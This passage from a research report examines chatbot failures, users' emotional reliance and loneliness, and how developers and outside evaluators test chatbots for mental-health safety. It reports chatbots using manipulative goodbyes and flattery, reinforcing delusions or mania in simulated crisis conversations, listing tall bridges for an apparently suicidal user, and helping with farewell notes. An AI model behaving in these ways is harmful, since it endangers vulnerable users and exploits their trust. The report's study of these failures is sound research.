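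Trust was higher when the robot acknowledged that it had misplaced or failed to grasp a piece, even if it said only that something might have gone wrong. Acknowledging that it had frozen made no detectable difference. In an earlier study that Tabatabaei and colleagues cite, a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that said nothing.

*When Robots Say No* (2025) describes another experiment with repeated failures. It compared apologies, denials, promises and explanations, and none restored trust to its original level. But people may not have had time to regain trust before the robot failed again.

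Trust can also grow despite regular errors. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe logistics workers who came to trust an imperfect AI planning system more as they learned to anticipate its suggestions and adjust them. Predictable errors may damage trust less because people can plan around them.

These findings may not apply to chatbots. Anyone can see a robot drop a puzzle piece, but a chatbot's wrong answer about medicine can look exactly like a right one. The robot's users also had no long history of confiding in it, as some chatbot users do. Such a history could make people more forgiving of a failure, or make the failure feel like a betrayal.

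The finding about promises still gives companies a reason for caution, because a chatbot's promise never to repeat a mistake does not by itself change the underlying model. If the chatbot repeats the mistake in a later conversation, the user may trust it less both for the mistake and for the broken promise.

### Why use can rise while trust does not

National surveys show that people can use AI more without trusting it more. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the share of US adults who had used AI to research topics they were curious about rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026. The share who thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time was largely unchanged, at 21%.

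Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* shows the same pattern in a larger survey over a longer period. The share of US adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in summer 2026, while confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at about 46%. Among daily users, 48% said they were worried about AI, so regular use does not seem to remove people's worries.

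Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%. Yet in a December 2025 YouGov survey, 51% of Generation Z used AI tools at least weekly, compared with 35% of all adults.

People can use something they don't fully trust if its mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch. A man may ask ChatGPT to suggest a film without trusting it to advise him on his divorce. In the Quinnipiac poll, 49% trusted AI information only some of the time, which is enough for many everyday tasks. *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that ChatGPT users became more cautious after meeting deceptive information but trusted the technology more when they saw advantages in using it.

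Some people have little choice about whether to use AI. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job required it. People who use a chatbot for emotional support may face a different pressure. Some participants in Vecchione and colleagues' study kept using assistants because therapy was too expensive.

A steady average can also hide large changes. Between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence in AI fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. These shifts nearly cancelled out, but they suggest that politics can affect people's answers about trust regardless of how their own chatbots have behaved.

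The surveys mostly ask about AI in general. In the Quinnipiac poll, only 15% had used it for personal advice and 5% for companionship. The published results also don't separate people whose chatbot had failed them from everyone else, so they can't show how a failure changes trust. The results do fit Vecchione and colleagues' argument that continued use is not evidence of trust, which means a company that judges trust by its number of active users could miss a serious decline.

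### How the failures compare

The table brings together the evidence on each kind of failure. "Probably" marks an inference from related evidence.

| Failure type | Can users see it? | Effect on trust in the chatbot | Effect on trust in the company | Effect on reliance | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Only if they check or already know the answer | Falls, probably less if the chatbot corrects itself | Little evidence | Many keep using it but check its answers | Moderate, from short experiments and forum posts |
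| Manipulative goodbye | Often on reflection, less easily in the moment | Probably falls | Probably falls, since people hold the company more responsible | Keeps people chatting briefly, though some tactics increase their stated intention to leave | Good for immediate behaviour, weak for trust |
| Flattery | Often not | Rises | Little evidence | Probably rises, since people are more willing to return | Good for short-term effects |
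| Exposure of private data | Usually not until a notice or news report | Unclear, and may survive if users blame the company | Probably falls | Unknown | Very weak |
| Harmful reply to someone in distress | The words are visible, but the person may take them for support | Can stay high or even rise, though some users turn against the chatbot | Falls among people who sue | Some return repeatedly, while others try to stop | Weak, from lawsuits and individual accounts |
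| Abrupt safety fix or product removal | Yes, at once | Probably falls if the chatbot seems like a different one | Falls among users who protest | Some stay, some move to another chatbot and some stop | Moderate for distress, weak for trust |

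## Is emotional reliance bad for people's wellbeing?

Talking to a chatbot usually makes people feel less lonely straight afterwards. Over a few weeks that benefit seems to fade, and in the largest experiment so far, daily personal conversations left people lonelier. It is less clear whether emotional reliance causes this harm, because most researchers have measured how much people use a chatbot rather than their reliance on it. Someone who chats for five minutes a day because a study pays them to may not rely on the chatbot at all.

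### Relief in the short term

The best evidence that chatbots help comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes on one of five activities and rated their loneliness from 0 to 100 before and after. One of the activities was chatting with an earlier version of Jessie, the companion chatbot from the farewell experiments.

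| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to the companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to the companion, believing it was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 (not a reliable change) |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The companion reduced loneliness about as much as a person did. But groups of around 50 are too small to establish that the two are equally good, and the person was a stranger typing on a crowdwork site. The companion also looks better compared with doing nothing because people who did nothing became lonelier. The researchers excluded about half of their recruits, mostly for misunderstanding one confusing question, but the results held when they added those people back.

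In a second experiment, 314 people talked to a newer version of Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. Loneliness fell by about six points in a typical session, from 36.6 to 30.7, but the relief doesn't seem to have lasted until the next day. The chatbot group's average before each chat was about the same as the other group's, which was roughly 36 according to the researchers' model. Loneliness also fell gradually over the week in both groups, possibly because people experienced the daily check-ins as caring.

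A third experiment, with 1,381 people, helps explain why companion chatbots relieve loneliness. The companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, and a formal, unemotional assistant built on the same model reduced it by 2.1. A chatbot that could only help with arithmetic, grammar and unit conversion made no difference. People felt much more heard by the companion than by the assistant (71 out of 100, compared with 25), and this difference statistically accounted for most of the companion's advantage. An ordinary general-purpose assistant, which is friendlier than the one in the experiment, would probably have an effect between the two.

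A longer comparison with human contact was less favourable to the chatbot. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 296 first-year students to text an unfamiliar student, chat with a supportive AI "friend", or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Students reported less negative mood after talking to the chatbot than after journaling, but only those who texted another student were less lonely at the end.

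Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to return empathy to a person. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it. That is plausible, though a fellow student, unlike Sam, can also become a friend on campus. Both teams' results make sense if a chatbot improves someone's mood for a while without making their life less lonely.

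Other favourable evidence is harder to interpret. *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 612 people in China and found that users who were more attached to their AI companion were less lonely and reported higher wellbeing. The survey may have missed people who had already deleted their companion because it made them miserable. Maurich Novelli and colleagues cite stronger evidence, a national randomised trial in which a chatbot that experts had tuned for mental health reduced depression, anxiety and the risk of eating disorders. But the trial tested a purpose-built product, so it doesn't show that Replika or ChatGPT would have the same effects.

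### Worse off after a month

The strongest evidence of harm comes from France. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked about half of their 12,365 participants to hold at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while a control group carried on as usual. By the end, the chatbot group was lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the control group, and ate more dinners alone.

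Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, adds that people in the chatbot group spent less time with friends and family, although they had found the conversations pleasant. Fréget told her that AI conversations may sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving people a little less inclined to go out or call somebody.

This experiment deserves more weight than most. Because participants were randomly assigned, the two groups should have started out equally lonely on average. The researchers also published their analysis plan in January 2026, which limits their freedom to pick the worst results afterwards. The finding about dinners adds weight too, because a change in how people spend their evenings is less open to interpretation than a change in mood.

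But with about 6,000 people in each group, a difference as small as 0.04 standard deviations would be statistically significant, so consistent findings don't by themselves show that the harm was large.

The control group also had no daily task. If thinking about their problems every evening makes people feel worse, a diary might have had some of the same effect as the chatbot. The UBC students who wrote journal entries are a better comparison in this respect, and Sam did no worse than the journal. The French participants also talked to a chatbot because researchers asked them to, and people who seek one out could gain or lose more.

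Much of the apparent conflict between these experiments comes from their different comparisons. De Freitas and colleagues compared 15 minutes with a chatbot to 15 minutes of something else, while Fréget and colleagues compared a month with daily AI conversations to a month of ordinary life. Talking to a chatbot can be better than sitting alone but worse than the phone call it replaces. The British experiment's null result on wellbeing is also consistent with this explanation, because it compared warm chatbots with cold ones, and both take up time.

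### The trial by MIT and OpenAI

Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI tested whether the kind of chatbot or the kind of conversation affects users' wellbeing. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants were 40 years old on average, about half were women, and most had never used a companion app.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of three ChatGPT versions and three kinds of conversation. The versions were text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, and an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. Some people chose their own topics. Others received a daily personal prompt, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for, and the rest received a daily impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped technology.

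| Outcome | Scale | Average at first measurement | People who used the chatbot longer each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | 2.22 | Were lonelier at the end |
| Socialising with people | 0 to 5 | 3.23 | Socialised less |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1 to 5 | 1.45 | Were more dependent |
| Problematic use, such as compulsive use | 1 to 5 | 1.20 | Had more problematic use |

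In the revised paper, Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes. An earlier version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), had reported that voice reduced loneliness and dependence at moderate levels of use and that personal topics slightly increased loneliness. News reports and papers that repeat those earlier findings are out of date.

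Participants spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, but individual averages ranged from one minute to almost 28. Those who spent more time with it each day still did worse on all four outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

The researchers accounted for each person's initial scores, so the pattern isn't just lonely people talking more from the beginning. However, they did not assign anyone to heavy use. If a woman's relationship ended in the second week, she might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more, and the data would look as though talking had made her lonely. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the month. The study had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not tell whether the holidays or the season explained either change.

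The earlier version also reported which people fared worse. Older participants and those who had used companion apps before became more dependent. People who had stronger attachment tendencies or avoided their own emotions ended up lonelier. Women socialised less than men by the end. People whose chatbot spoke in the voice of the opposite gender were lonelier and more dependent.

These analyses were exploratory, and the researchers tested many characteristics, so some of the links probably arose by chance. The link between trust and dependence is more interesting because it remained in the revised paper, as did a similar link between social attraction to the chatbot and dependence. But the researchers asked about trust only at the end, when dependence could already have increased it.

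OpenAI's own usage data are consistent with the trial's results. MIT Media Lab's *ChatGPT may be making us lonelier* summarises the data as showing that only a small number of people rely on ChatGPT for emotional support, but that they are among its heaviest users. If chatbots do harm heavy users, the average effect across all users could be close to zero while a fairly small group suffers most of the harm.

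### Which comes first, chatbot use or loneliness?

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months to find out whether people turn to chatbots because they are lonely or become lonely from using them (*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, *Psychological Science*, 2026).

They surveyed people four times, at intervals of four months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 26% to 30% of participants were using chatbots socially at any given time, for example for regular conversation or advice on life decisions. The logic of separating the two directions can be written as a pair of equations, in which L is loneliness, U is social chatbot use, and the numbers mark two successive surveys:

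- L₂ = aL₁ + bU₁
- U₂ = cU₁ + dL₁

The value of b shows whether chatbot use predicts later loneliness among people who were equally lonely at the start, and d shows whether loneliness predicts later use among people who had been using chatbots equally often. If lonely people seek out chatbots but chatbot use doesn't affect loneliness, d should be positive and b should be zero. If both are positive, loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other.

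When Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, they found evidence that loneliness predicted more chatbot use later and that chatbot use predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected used chatbots more four months later, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

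It is fairly likely that loneliness leads people to chatbots, since that result appeared with both measures. It is less certain that chatbot use leads to loneliness, since that result appeared only with the single question. The broader measure is more stable, so it might have missed a small change that the single question detected. Or the single question, which is noisier, may have produced a false positive. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

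Timing also can't rule out every other cause. The researchers allowed for some, including breakups, house moves and becoming a parent. But a friendship that slowly soured over the year could have driven someone to a chatbot in the spring and left him isolated by the summer, even if the chatbot had no effect. Fewer than half of the participants (979 of 2,149) completed all four surveys, so the results may not hold for those who dropped out, who could have been the loneliest.

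### Signs of overreliance in real conversations

Transcripts can show what reliance looks like from one message to the next, which questionnaires can't. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published an analysis of conversations that adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated to research. They excluded transcripts that were purely storytelling, because a fictional character's lines are weak evidence of the user's own feelings. This left 114 transcripts from 110 people.

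The researchers built a taxonomy that lists behaviours and harms separately. They derived 14 behaviours relevant to emotional overreliance from 44 earlier papers. Examples include deferring to the AI about one's own feelings and becoming distressed when the relationship changes. They derived 35 kinds of relational harm from another 69 papers. These harms could affect the user, a particular relationship or the user's wider social life. Three to five people independently coded each transcript, and the researchers kept only the labels that a majority supported.

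At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 transcripts (63.2%), but observable relational harm appeared in only 12 (10.5%). The first figure is easy to misread because some of the behaviours are much more worrying than others.

| Behaviour | Transcripts (of 114) | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 58 | 457 |
| Sharing private life | 35 | 608 |
| Trusting its personal advice | 22 | 201 |
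| Depending on it for comfort | 16 | 178 |
| Deferring to it on emotional judgements | 13 | 87 |
| Claiming that only the AI can meet a need | 5 | 16 |
| Saying there is no need to talk to others | 5 | 5 |
| Returning compulsively | 1 | 1 |

The two most common behaviours are close to the intended use of companion apps. Someone who asks Replika about its "life as a spy" and then describes her own day has shown both, and most people wouldn't call that compulsive, exclusive or damaging to her autonomy. The behaviours that best fit those descriptions were rare. The 63.2% therefore counts conversations with a possible warning sign, and the share of users who were overreliant was probably much lower.

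Even within the 72 transcripts, the behaviours were concentrated in a few. Overall, 9.8% of users' messages showed one of the behaviours, and five transcripts contained about 61% of those messages. Emotional reliance on ChatGPT is similarly concentrated in a small group of users.

Signs of overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts and visible harm in 10.5%. Even if all 12 transcripts with harm were among the 72 with warning signs, the other 60 showed no visible harm. A company that interrupted every conversation with warning signs would therefore disturb at least five people for each one whose conversation showed harm, and some of those people might lose a source of comfort. Nguyen and colleagues suggest responding instead to patterns that recur or combine, such as frequent deference together with growing distress.

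The gap doesn't prove that the other 60 users were fine. Transcripts can't show harm outside the chat, such as a missed dinner with friends or a wife no longer confiding in her husband. For half of the people whose transcripts had usable dates, the record covered a few hours or less, too little time for slow harm to appear. On the other hand, the harm category included fairly mild events, such as annoyance at a reply, and counted dependency as a harm, so some overlap with overreliance was inevitable.

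Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether open language models could find the behaviours automatically. At least one set-up worked satisfactorily for 12 of the 14 behaviours. The models missed every example of the other two, compulsive return and having no need to talk to others. Those are among the clearest signs of overreliance, but the researchers had only six examples of the two combined.

The detectors would also do worse in ordinary use than the results suggest, because users deferred to the AI on an emotional judgement in one in five test messages, but in only about 0.7% of their messages in the full set of conversations. In the test, the best detector found roughly 93% of these cases, and roughly 93% of its flags were correct. This means it wrongly flagged about 1.75% of the other messages. With the same error rates in the full set, only about a quarter of its flags would be correct.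 That share might be higher in practice, since the researchers deliberately made half of the other test messages confusing.

### Who is most at risk

To show that lonely people are at special risk, researchers would have to show that chatbots affect them more than other people, and few studies have been designed to do this. Most of the evidence shows only which users feel worse, and lonely people score badly on loneliness scales whether or not they use chatbots.

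The link between heavy chatbot use and lower wellbeing is clearest among people with little other support. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, 244 of whom also donated their chats. Among people with small social networks, heavier use was linked to lower wellbeing, especially if they had come mainly for companionship. Those more willing to share sensitive information also tended to feel worse. Across all users, however, heavy use at first appeared to be linked to higher wellbeing, and people who were proud of their use or found it meaningful did well.

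Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes found something similar in a survey of 404 regular users of companion chatbots. The amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, but social network size, neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions) and problematic use did. In both surveys, people with few friends may have turned to chatbots because they already felt bad. Still, the surveys suggest that hours of use are a poor way to identify who is struggling.

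The people with the least support might also have the most to gain. Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that people who were lonelier at the start of De Freitas and colleagues' experiments felt less lonely after using the chatbot. Some of that drop could have happened anyway, because unusually high scores tend to fall when people answer the same questions again. Elizabeth Dunn, who also worked on the UBC experiment, says AI companions could be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly, since students have many other chances to meet people. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. A pilot can't rule out other causes unless it also follows similar people who don't use the chatbot.

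There is also little evidence about teenagers. Fang and colleagues' trial, the French experiment, the donated conversations and Folk and Dunn's surveys all involved adults. Teenagers feature in several of the best-known lawsuits, but these studies can't show whether chatbots affect them differently. Older participants became more dependent than younger ones in the MIT and OpenAI trial, but this doesn't show that teenagers are at less risk, because the younger participants were also adults.

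The effect of existing illness is even harder to assess, because a trial of the general public will include few people with any particular diagnosis. Maurich Novelli and colleagues argue that chatbots may respond less accurately and less safely to people with complex psychological disorders, partly because mental health data are private and so scarce in training. This gives reason to expect a higher risk, but nobody has measured how much higher. The trial of the purpose-built chatbot shows that people with symptoms can benefit when experts design the conversation for them.

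### Harm from reliance and harm from failures

Emotional reliance can hurt people even if the chatbot never does anything wrong, and it can also leave them vulnerable when the chatbot fails. A useful test for telling these harms apart is whether the harm would still have happened if every reply had been good.

P12, a user in Nguyen and colleagues' study, confided in a chatbot about her boyfriend and kept asking for its advice. In the researchers' paraphrase, she said she felt sad to be talking to an AI because she seemed to have nobody else. She also warned that if the relationship ended badly, "I'll hold you responsible". Better replies might have helped her, but they would not have given her a friend, and she would still have handed over a decision that was hers to make. Another user felt guilty for not spending enough time with her AI partner, which can happen even when none of the chatbot's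 replies are dangerous.

A second case shows the other kind of harm. P6 told Replika that his wife of 20 years had cheated on him, and it responded by asking for his name. He was already heartbroken, and now he felt ignored. The reply would have meant little to someone testing the app out of curiosity, but it hurt him because he had turned to the chatbot for help. Grief after a product change is similar because the company's decision causes the loss and the user's attachment makes it painful.

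Some cases don't fit either description. When a chatbot encouraged P11 to see a therapist, she replied that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself. The suggestion was reasonable in general, but it reminded her of help she couldn't get. Maurich Novelli and colleagues quote a user who felt rejected when a chatbot's safeguards activated and said "it seems like you lost your last chance to talk to people". Whether these cases count as failures depends on whether a chatbot should be expected to know what other support someone has.

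Sycophancy blurs the line further because this failure can occur in almost every conversation. The French participants were using ordinary AI tools, which often flatter, so the experiment can't separate the effects of flattery from those of time spent with a chatbot. If flattery made them dwell on grievances, a less sycophantic chatbot might have done them no harm. But if they were lonelier because the conversations replaced dinners with friends, even a perfectly honest chatbot would have had the same effect.

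Reliance also increases the danger from rarer failures. Someone who consults a chatbot ten times a day has more chances to receive a harmful reply than someone who consults it once a month. She is probably also more willing to act on it, and may have fewer people around to object. Her wellbeing could stay good until she receives such a reply.

Trials that measure average wellbeing are poorly suited to detecting rare, serious harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot's replies seriously harm one user in 10,000 each month. A month-long trial with 981 participants would have about a 91% chance of including no such case. Even the French experiment, in which roughly 6,000 people talked to chatbots, would be slightly more likely than not to include none. Among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025, the same rate would mean 80,000 people seriously harmed each month.

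## How do researchers test chatbots for these failures?

Most safety testing involves no real users, because trials with volunteers can miss rare, serious harm and trying out dangerous replies on suicidal people would be unethical. Instead, researchers write messages that someone in distress might send, or have a second language model play that person, and then grade the chatbot's replies. They mainly look for harmful replies and, to a lesser extent, for replies that encourage emotional reliance. Researchers use other methods to find security failures, such as checking servers and app code for faults.

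### From single answers to whole conversations

The simplest test grades a chatbot's reply to a single message. USC Viterbi's *Can ChatGPT Be Your Therapist?* describes a study in which University of Southern California researchers gave three language models 100 real questions from CounselChat, a forum where licensed therapists answer anonymous users. A hundred mental health professionals graded the answers for safety and quality.

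A single reply can reveal a serious failure. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from WeVal, a public testing platform. The model is told to act as a therapist, and a user who has just lost a job asks for a list of tall bridges. GPT-5 supplied the list. A good reply would have recognised the possible suicidal intent, withheld the list and responded to the distress.

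But a chatbot can pass such a test and still fail later in a conversation, as the Character.AI "therapist" did in the consumer groups' test. Researchers can test later replies by writing most of a long conversation in advance, including the chatbot's side, and having the model produce only the last reply. This method requires few resources and gives every model the same text. However, the tested model might never have given the earlier replies itself. If those replies flattered the user, the test can't show whether this model would have done the same.

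A simulated user solves that problem, because each new message depends on what the chatbot has just written. The simulated user may back down or argue if the chatbot questions a suspicion, and may become more certain if the chatbot agrees. Morrin and colleagues compare this with medical training, where examiners assess trainee doctors through whole conversations with actors rather than by their response to one scripted line.

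### How a simulated conversation becomes a score

In August 2026, the independent AI evaluator Transluce published what it calls the most expansive independent evaluation of how leading models respond to users in a mental health crisis. It covered 77 model variants from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek. The following example uses an invented user to show roughly how the test works.

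1. The researchers write a profile. This user is a 30-year-old man who has barely slept for a week, believes he has been chosen for a secret mission, and wants help planning it.
2. A language model plays the man and sends the first message. The tested chatbot replies, the simulated man responds to that reply, and the conversation continues.
3. Another language model, the judge, reads the conversation alongside written definitions of 14 behaviours. One of these is reinforcing delusions, and another is helping the user to reach human support.
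4. The researchers repeat the conversation, because both the chatbot and the simulated user can respond differently each time.
5. They calculate how often each behaviour occurred. If a model reinforced delusions in 30 of 300 relevant conversations, its rate would be 10%.

Transluce used 157 simulated users to generate more than 50,000 conversations with over a million messages, or about 20 messages per conversation, counting both the user's and the chatbot's. If the conversations were spread evenly, each variant had about four conversations with each simulated user.

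More than 30 clinical experts helped define and validate the 14 behaviours. Seven have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the other seven are more exploratory. Transluce checked its judges and simulated users using human labels and anonymised data from OpenAI and Anthropic on how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health.

GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the relevant conversations, compared with about 2% to 36% for the newest models. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide and directed users to human support more often.

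Even so, at least one recent model reinforced delusions or mania in 36% of these conversations. Transluce designed many of the simulated users as difficult cases, so real users would probably get such replies less often.

Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. For example, recent models still helped with creative writing when details suggested the story was about the user's own suicide. Some also helped with farewell notes to loved ones. These cases are hard because novelists write about suicide too, and a chatbot that refused every such request would fail people who did not intend to harm themselves.

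### OpenAI's tests of its own models

OpenAI publishes many of its results in system cards, documents that describe how it tested a model before release. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) introduced a test of emotional reliance. The test measures how often the model avoids replies that break the company's rules on unhealthy dependence or attachment. ChatGPT's default model from August 2025 complied 50.7% of the time, and the version released on 3 October complied 97.6%. On a similar test about delusions, psychosis and mania, compliance rose from 27.3% to 92.6%.

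OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a low starting score was almost guaranteed. The figures therefore don't mean that ChatGPT had been encouraging dependence in half of its emotional conversations. Choosing cases this way also exaggerates the improvement, because some of the old model's failures were due to chance, and an equally good model would have passed some of those cases.

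On the emotional reliance test, the share of replies that broke the rules fell by about 95%. OpenAI put the overall reduction in unsatisfactory responses at 65% to 80%, a figure that better reflects what users experienced.

#### Simulated users and a decline on self-harm

OpenAI has since added tests with simulated users who try to draw out bad replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for ChatGPT's August 2026 update, explains that these tests check every reply in the conversation instead of only the last. The score is the share of replies that comply with company policy.

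On self-harm, 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies broke the rules, up from 3.3% for the model it replaced. OpenAI called the increase statistically significant but released the model. It reported that undesirable responses had not increased in an experiment with real ChatGPT traffic, and said it would investigate why the two results differed.

Both results could be right. The simulated users push the chatbot much harder than most people do, so they may expose a weakness that rarely matters in ordinary use. But only a tiny share of users show signs of suicidal intent in a given week, so even a large online experiment includes relatively few of their conversations and could miss an increase in harmful replies to them.

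#### Results for teenagers

The August card was also the first with separate tests for users under 18, for whom OpenAI sets stricter rules on subjects such as emotional reliance and eating disorders. The table shows how often the replies followed those rules.

| Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 72.5% | 86.5% | 85.7% |
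| Sexual content | 96.2% | 97.1% | 98.4% |
| Eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% | 81.0% |
| Emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Gore | 83.2% | 87.2% | 86.7% |

OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences between these models and their predecessors. Presumably even the 17-point rise on eating disorders was not significant, which suggests that the test contains fairly few cases.

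OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is the card for the models that began replacing GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT in October. *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), reports that GPT-6 Luna scored 73.4% on the under-18 emotional reliance test, down from 92.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The article also reports lower scores on self-harm, gore and sexual content.

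A drop of 19 points would be hard to explain by chance alone, even if the test had only 50 cases. GPT-6 Luna is also widely used, because it is the model for people on ChatGPT's free and cheapest plans, who probably include most teenage users. As in the other tests, the cases are deliberately difficult, so the score doesn't mean that a quarter of GPT-6 Luna's replies to teenagers encourage dependence.

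A month earlier, OpenAI had said that GPT-6 Astra, a different model in the same family, applied age-appropriate boundaries more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results are compatible, but they show that a claim about one GPT-6 model may not hold for another. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October for GPT-6.1 Terra, again includes the under-18 tests and simulated users.

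#### Everyday problems as well as emergencies

Most of these tests concern emergencies or clear rule-breaking, but most people who talk to a chatbot about their feelings are not in a crisis. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) presented an open benchmark, a standard set of test cases that anyone can use, to cover a wider range of conversations. Its subjects include difficult relationships, everyday stress and supporting someone else. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop the benchmark.

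DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), an automatically generated brief, says that MentalHealthBench has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 weighted grading criteria, which would be about four per conversation. Specific criteria can reward a reply for being useful, whereas a test that only checks for rule-breaking gives full marks to a reply that is safe but unhelpful.

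### An outside test of ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and features for accounts it believes belong to people aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's media group Common Sense Media, had already tested ChatGPT with teen accounts in July and early August. It repeated the same prompts after the launch, sending more than 4,000 in total. In October, the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe for them.

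After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought necessary. It also scored below the institute's 95% threshold on three of the five severe harms that the institute treats as "Red Lines". Under OpenAI's own rules, ChatGPT should not imply that it has feelings or encourage emotional dependence, but it talked like a friend when the testers treated it like a person. Some protections worked, including its refusal of explicit sexual roleplay.

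The institute also tested parts of the product that a test of the language model alone would miss. For example, parental alerts often failed to arrive. OpenAI says ChatGPT can estimate a user's age. But over many days, test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

The institute describes the launch as a natural experiment and reports that some protections became worse with the new teen mode. But OpenAI had begun replacing ChatGPT's default model on 6 August, when the institute had finished or nearly finished its first round of tests. The later results therefore probably reflect a different model as well as the new mode. The model change matters because the August model did worse on self-harm in OpenAI's own tests with simulated users.

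The assessment also went out of date quickly. The institute published it on 7 October, the day OpenAI began moving paying users to GPT-6. Problems with age detection could easily have continued after the change, but the rate of missed referrals may have risen or fallen.

Philanthropies and companies fund the institute, including makers of some products it evaluates. The institute says it has complete editorial independence. Its harsh verdict on OpenAI's chatbot, the most popular one, gives little reason to suspect that funding made it lenient toward the company. Funding from a rival would raise the opposite worry, that the verdict was too harsh, so readers need to know who the funders are.

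### Why the results disagree

In OpenAI's August tests of under-18 conversations about self-harm, about 98% of replies complied with its rules, yet the Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of necessary referrals. The tests used different prompts, and OpenAI checked replies for forbidden content while the institute checked whether they included necessary content, such as a referral. If a teenager writes about wanting to disappear and the chatbot answers kindly but mentions no source of help, the reply could pass OpenAI's test and fail the institute's.

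Whether a model passes also depends on the threshold. OpenAI described its August results for teenagers as strong, but under the institute's 95% threshold, both new models would have failed on four of the six subjects: age-restricted goods and challenges, eating disorders, emotional reliance and gore. Neither description is wrong, because no score on deliberately difficult cases is obviously good enough. A threshold is easier to justify when it reflects how bad a failure would be and how often real users would encounter it.

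Results also depend on what researchers count. Suppose a chatbot has ten conversations of 20 replies each, and gives one harmful reply in each of five conversations. OpenAI's method, which counts replies, would give it a score of 97.5%, because 195 of the 200 replies are acceptable. Researchers who count conversations would find that the chatbot failed in half of them.

#### The model and the app

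Many researchers test a model through its programming interface, or API, which developers use to build their own products. Most people use an app, where the company may add filters, hidden instructions and links to crisis lines. OpenAI runs its standard safety tests without these additions, so the app could be safer than the tested model.

Transluce used special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to compare their chatbot apps with their APIs. The apps were not generally safer than the APIs, apart from showing banners that point users to sources of help. This is evidence against assuming that an app will correct its model's failures. But Transluce could test older models such as GPT-4o only through the API, and they may have behaved differently in the apps people used at the time.

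#### Who grades the replies

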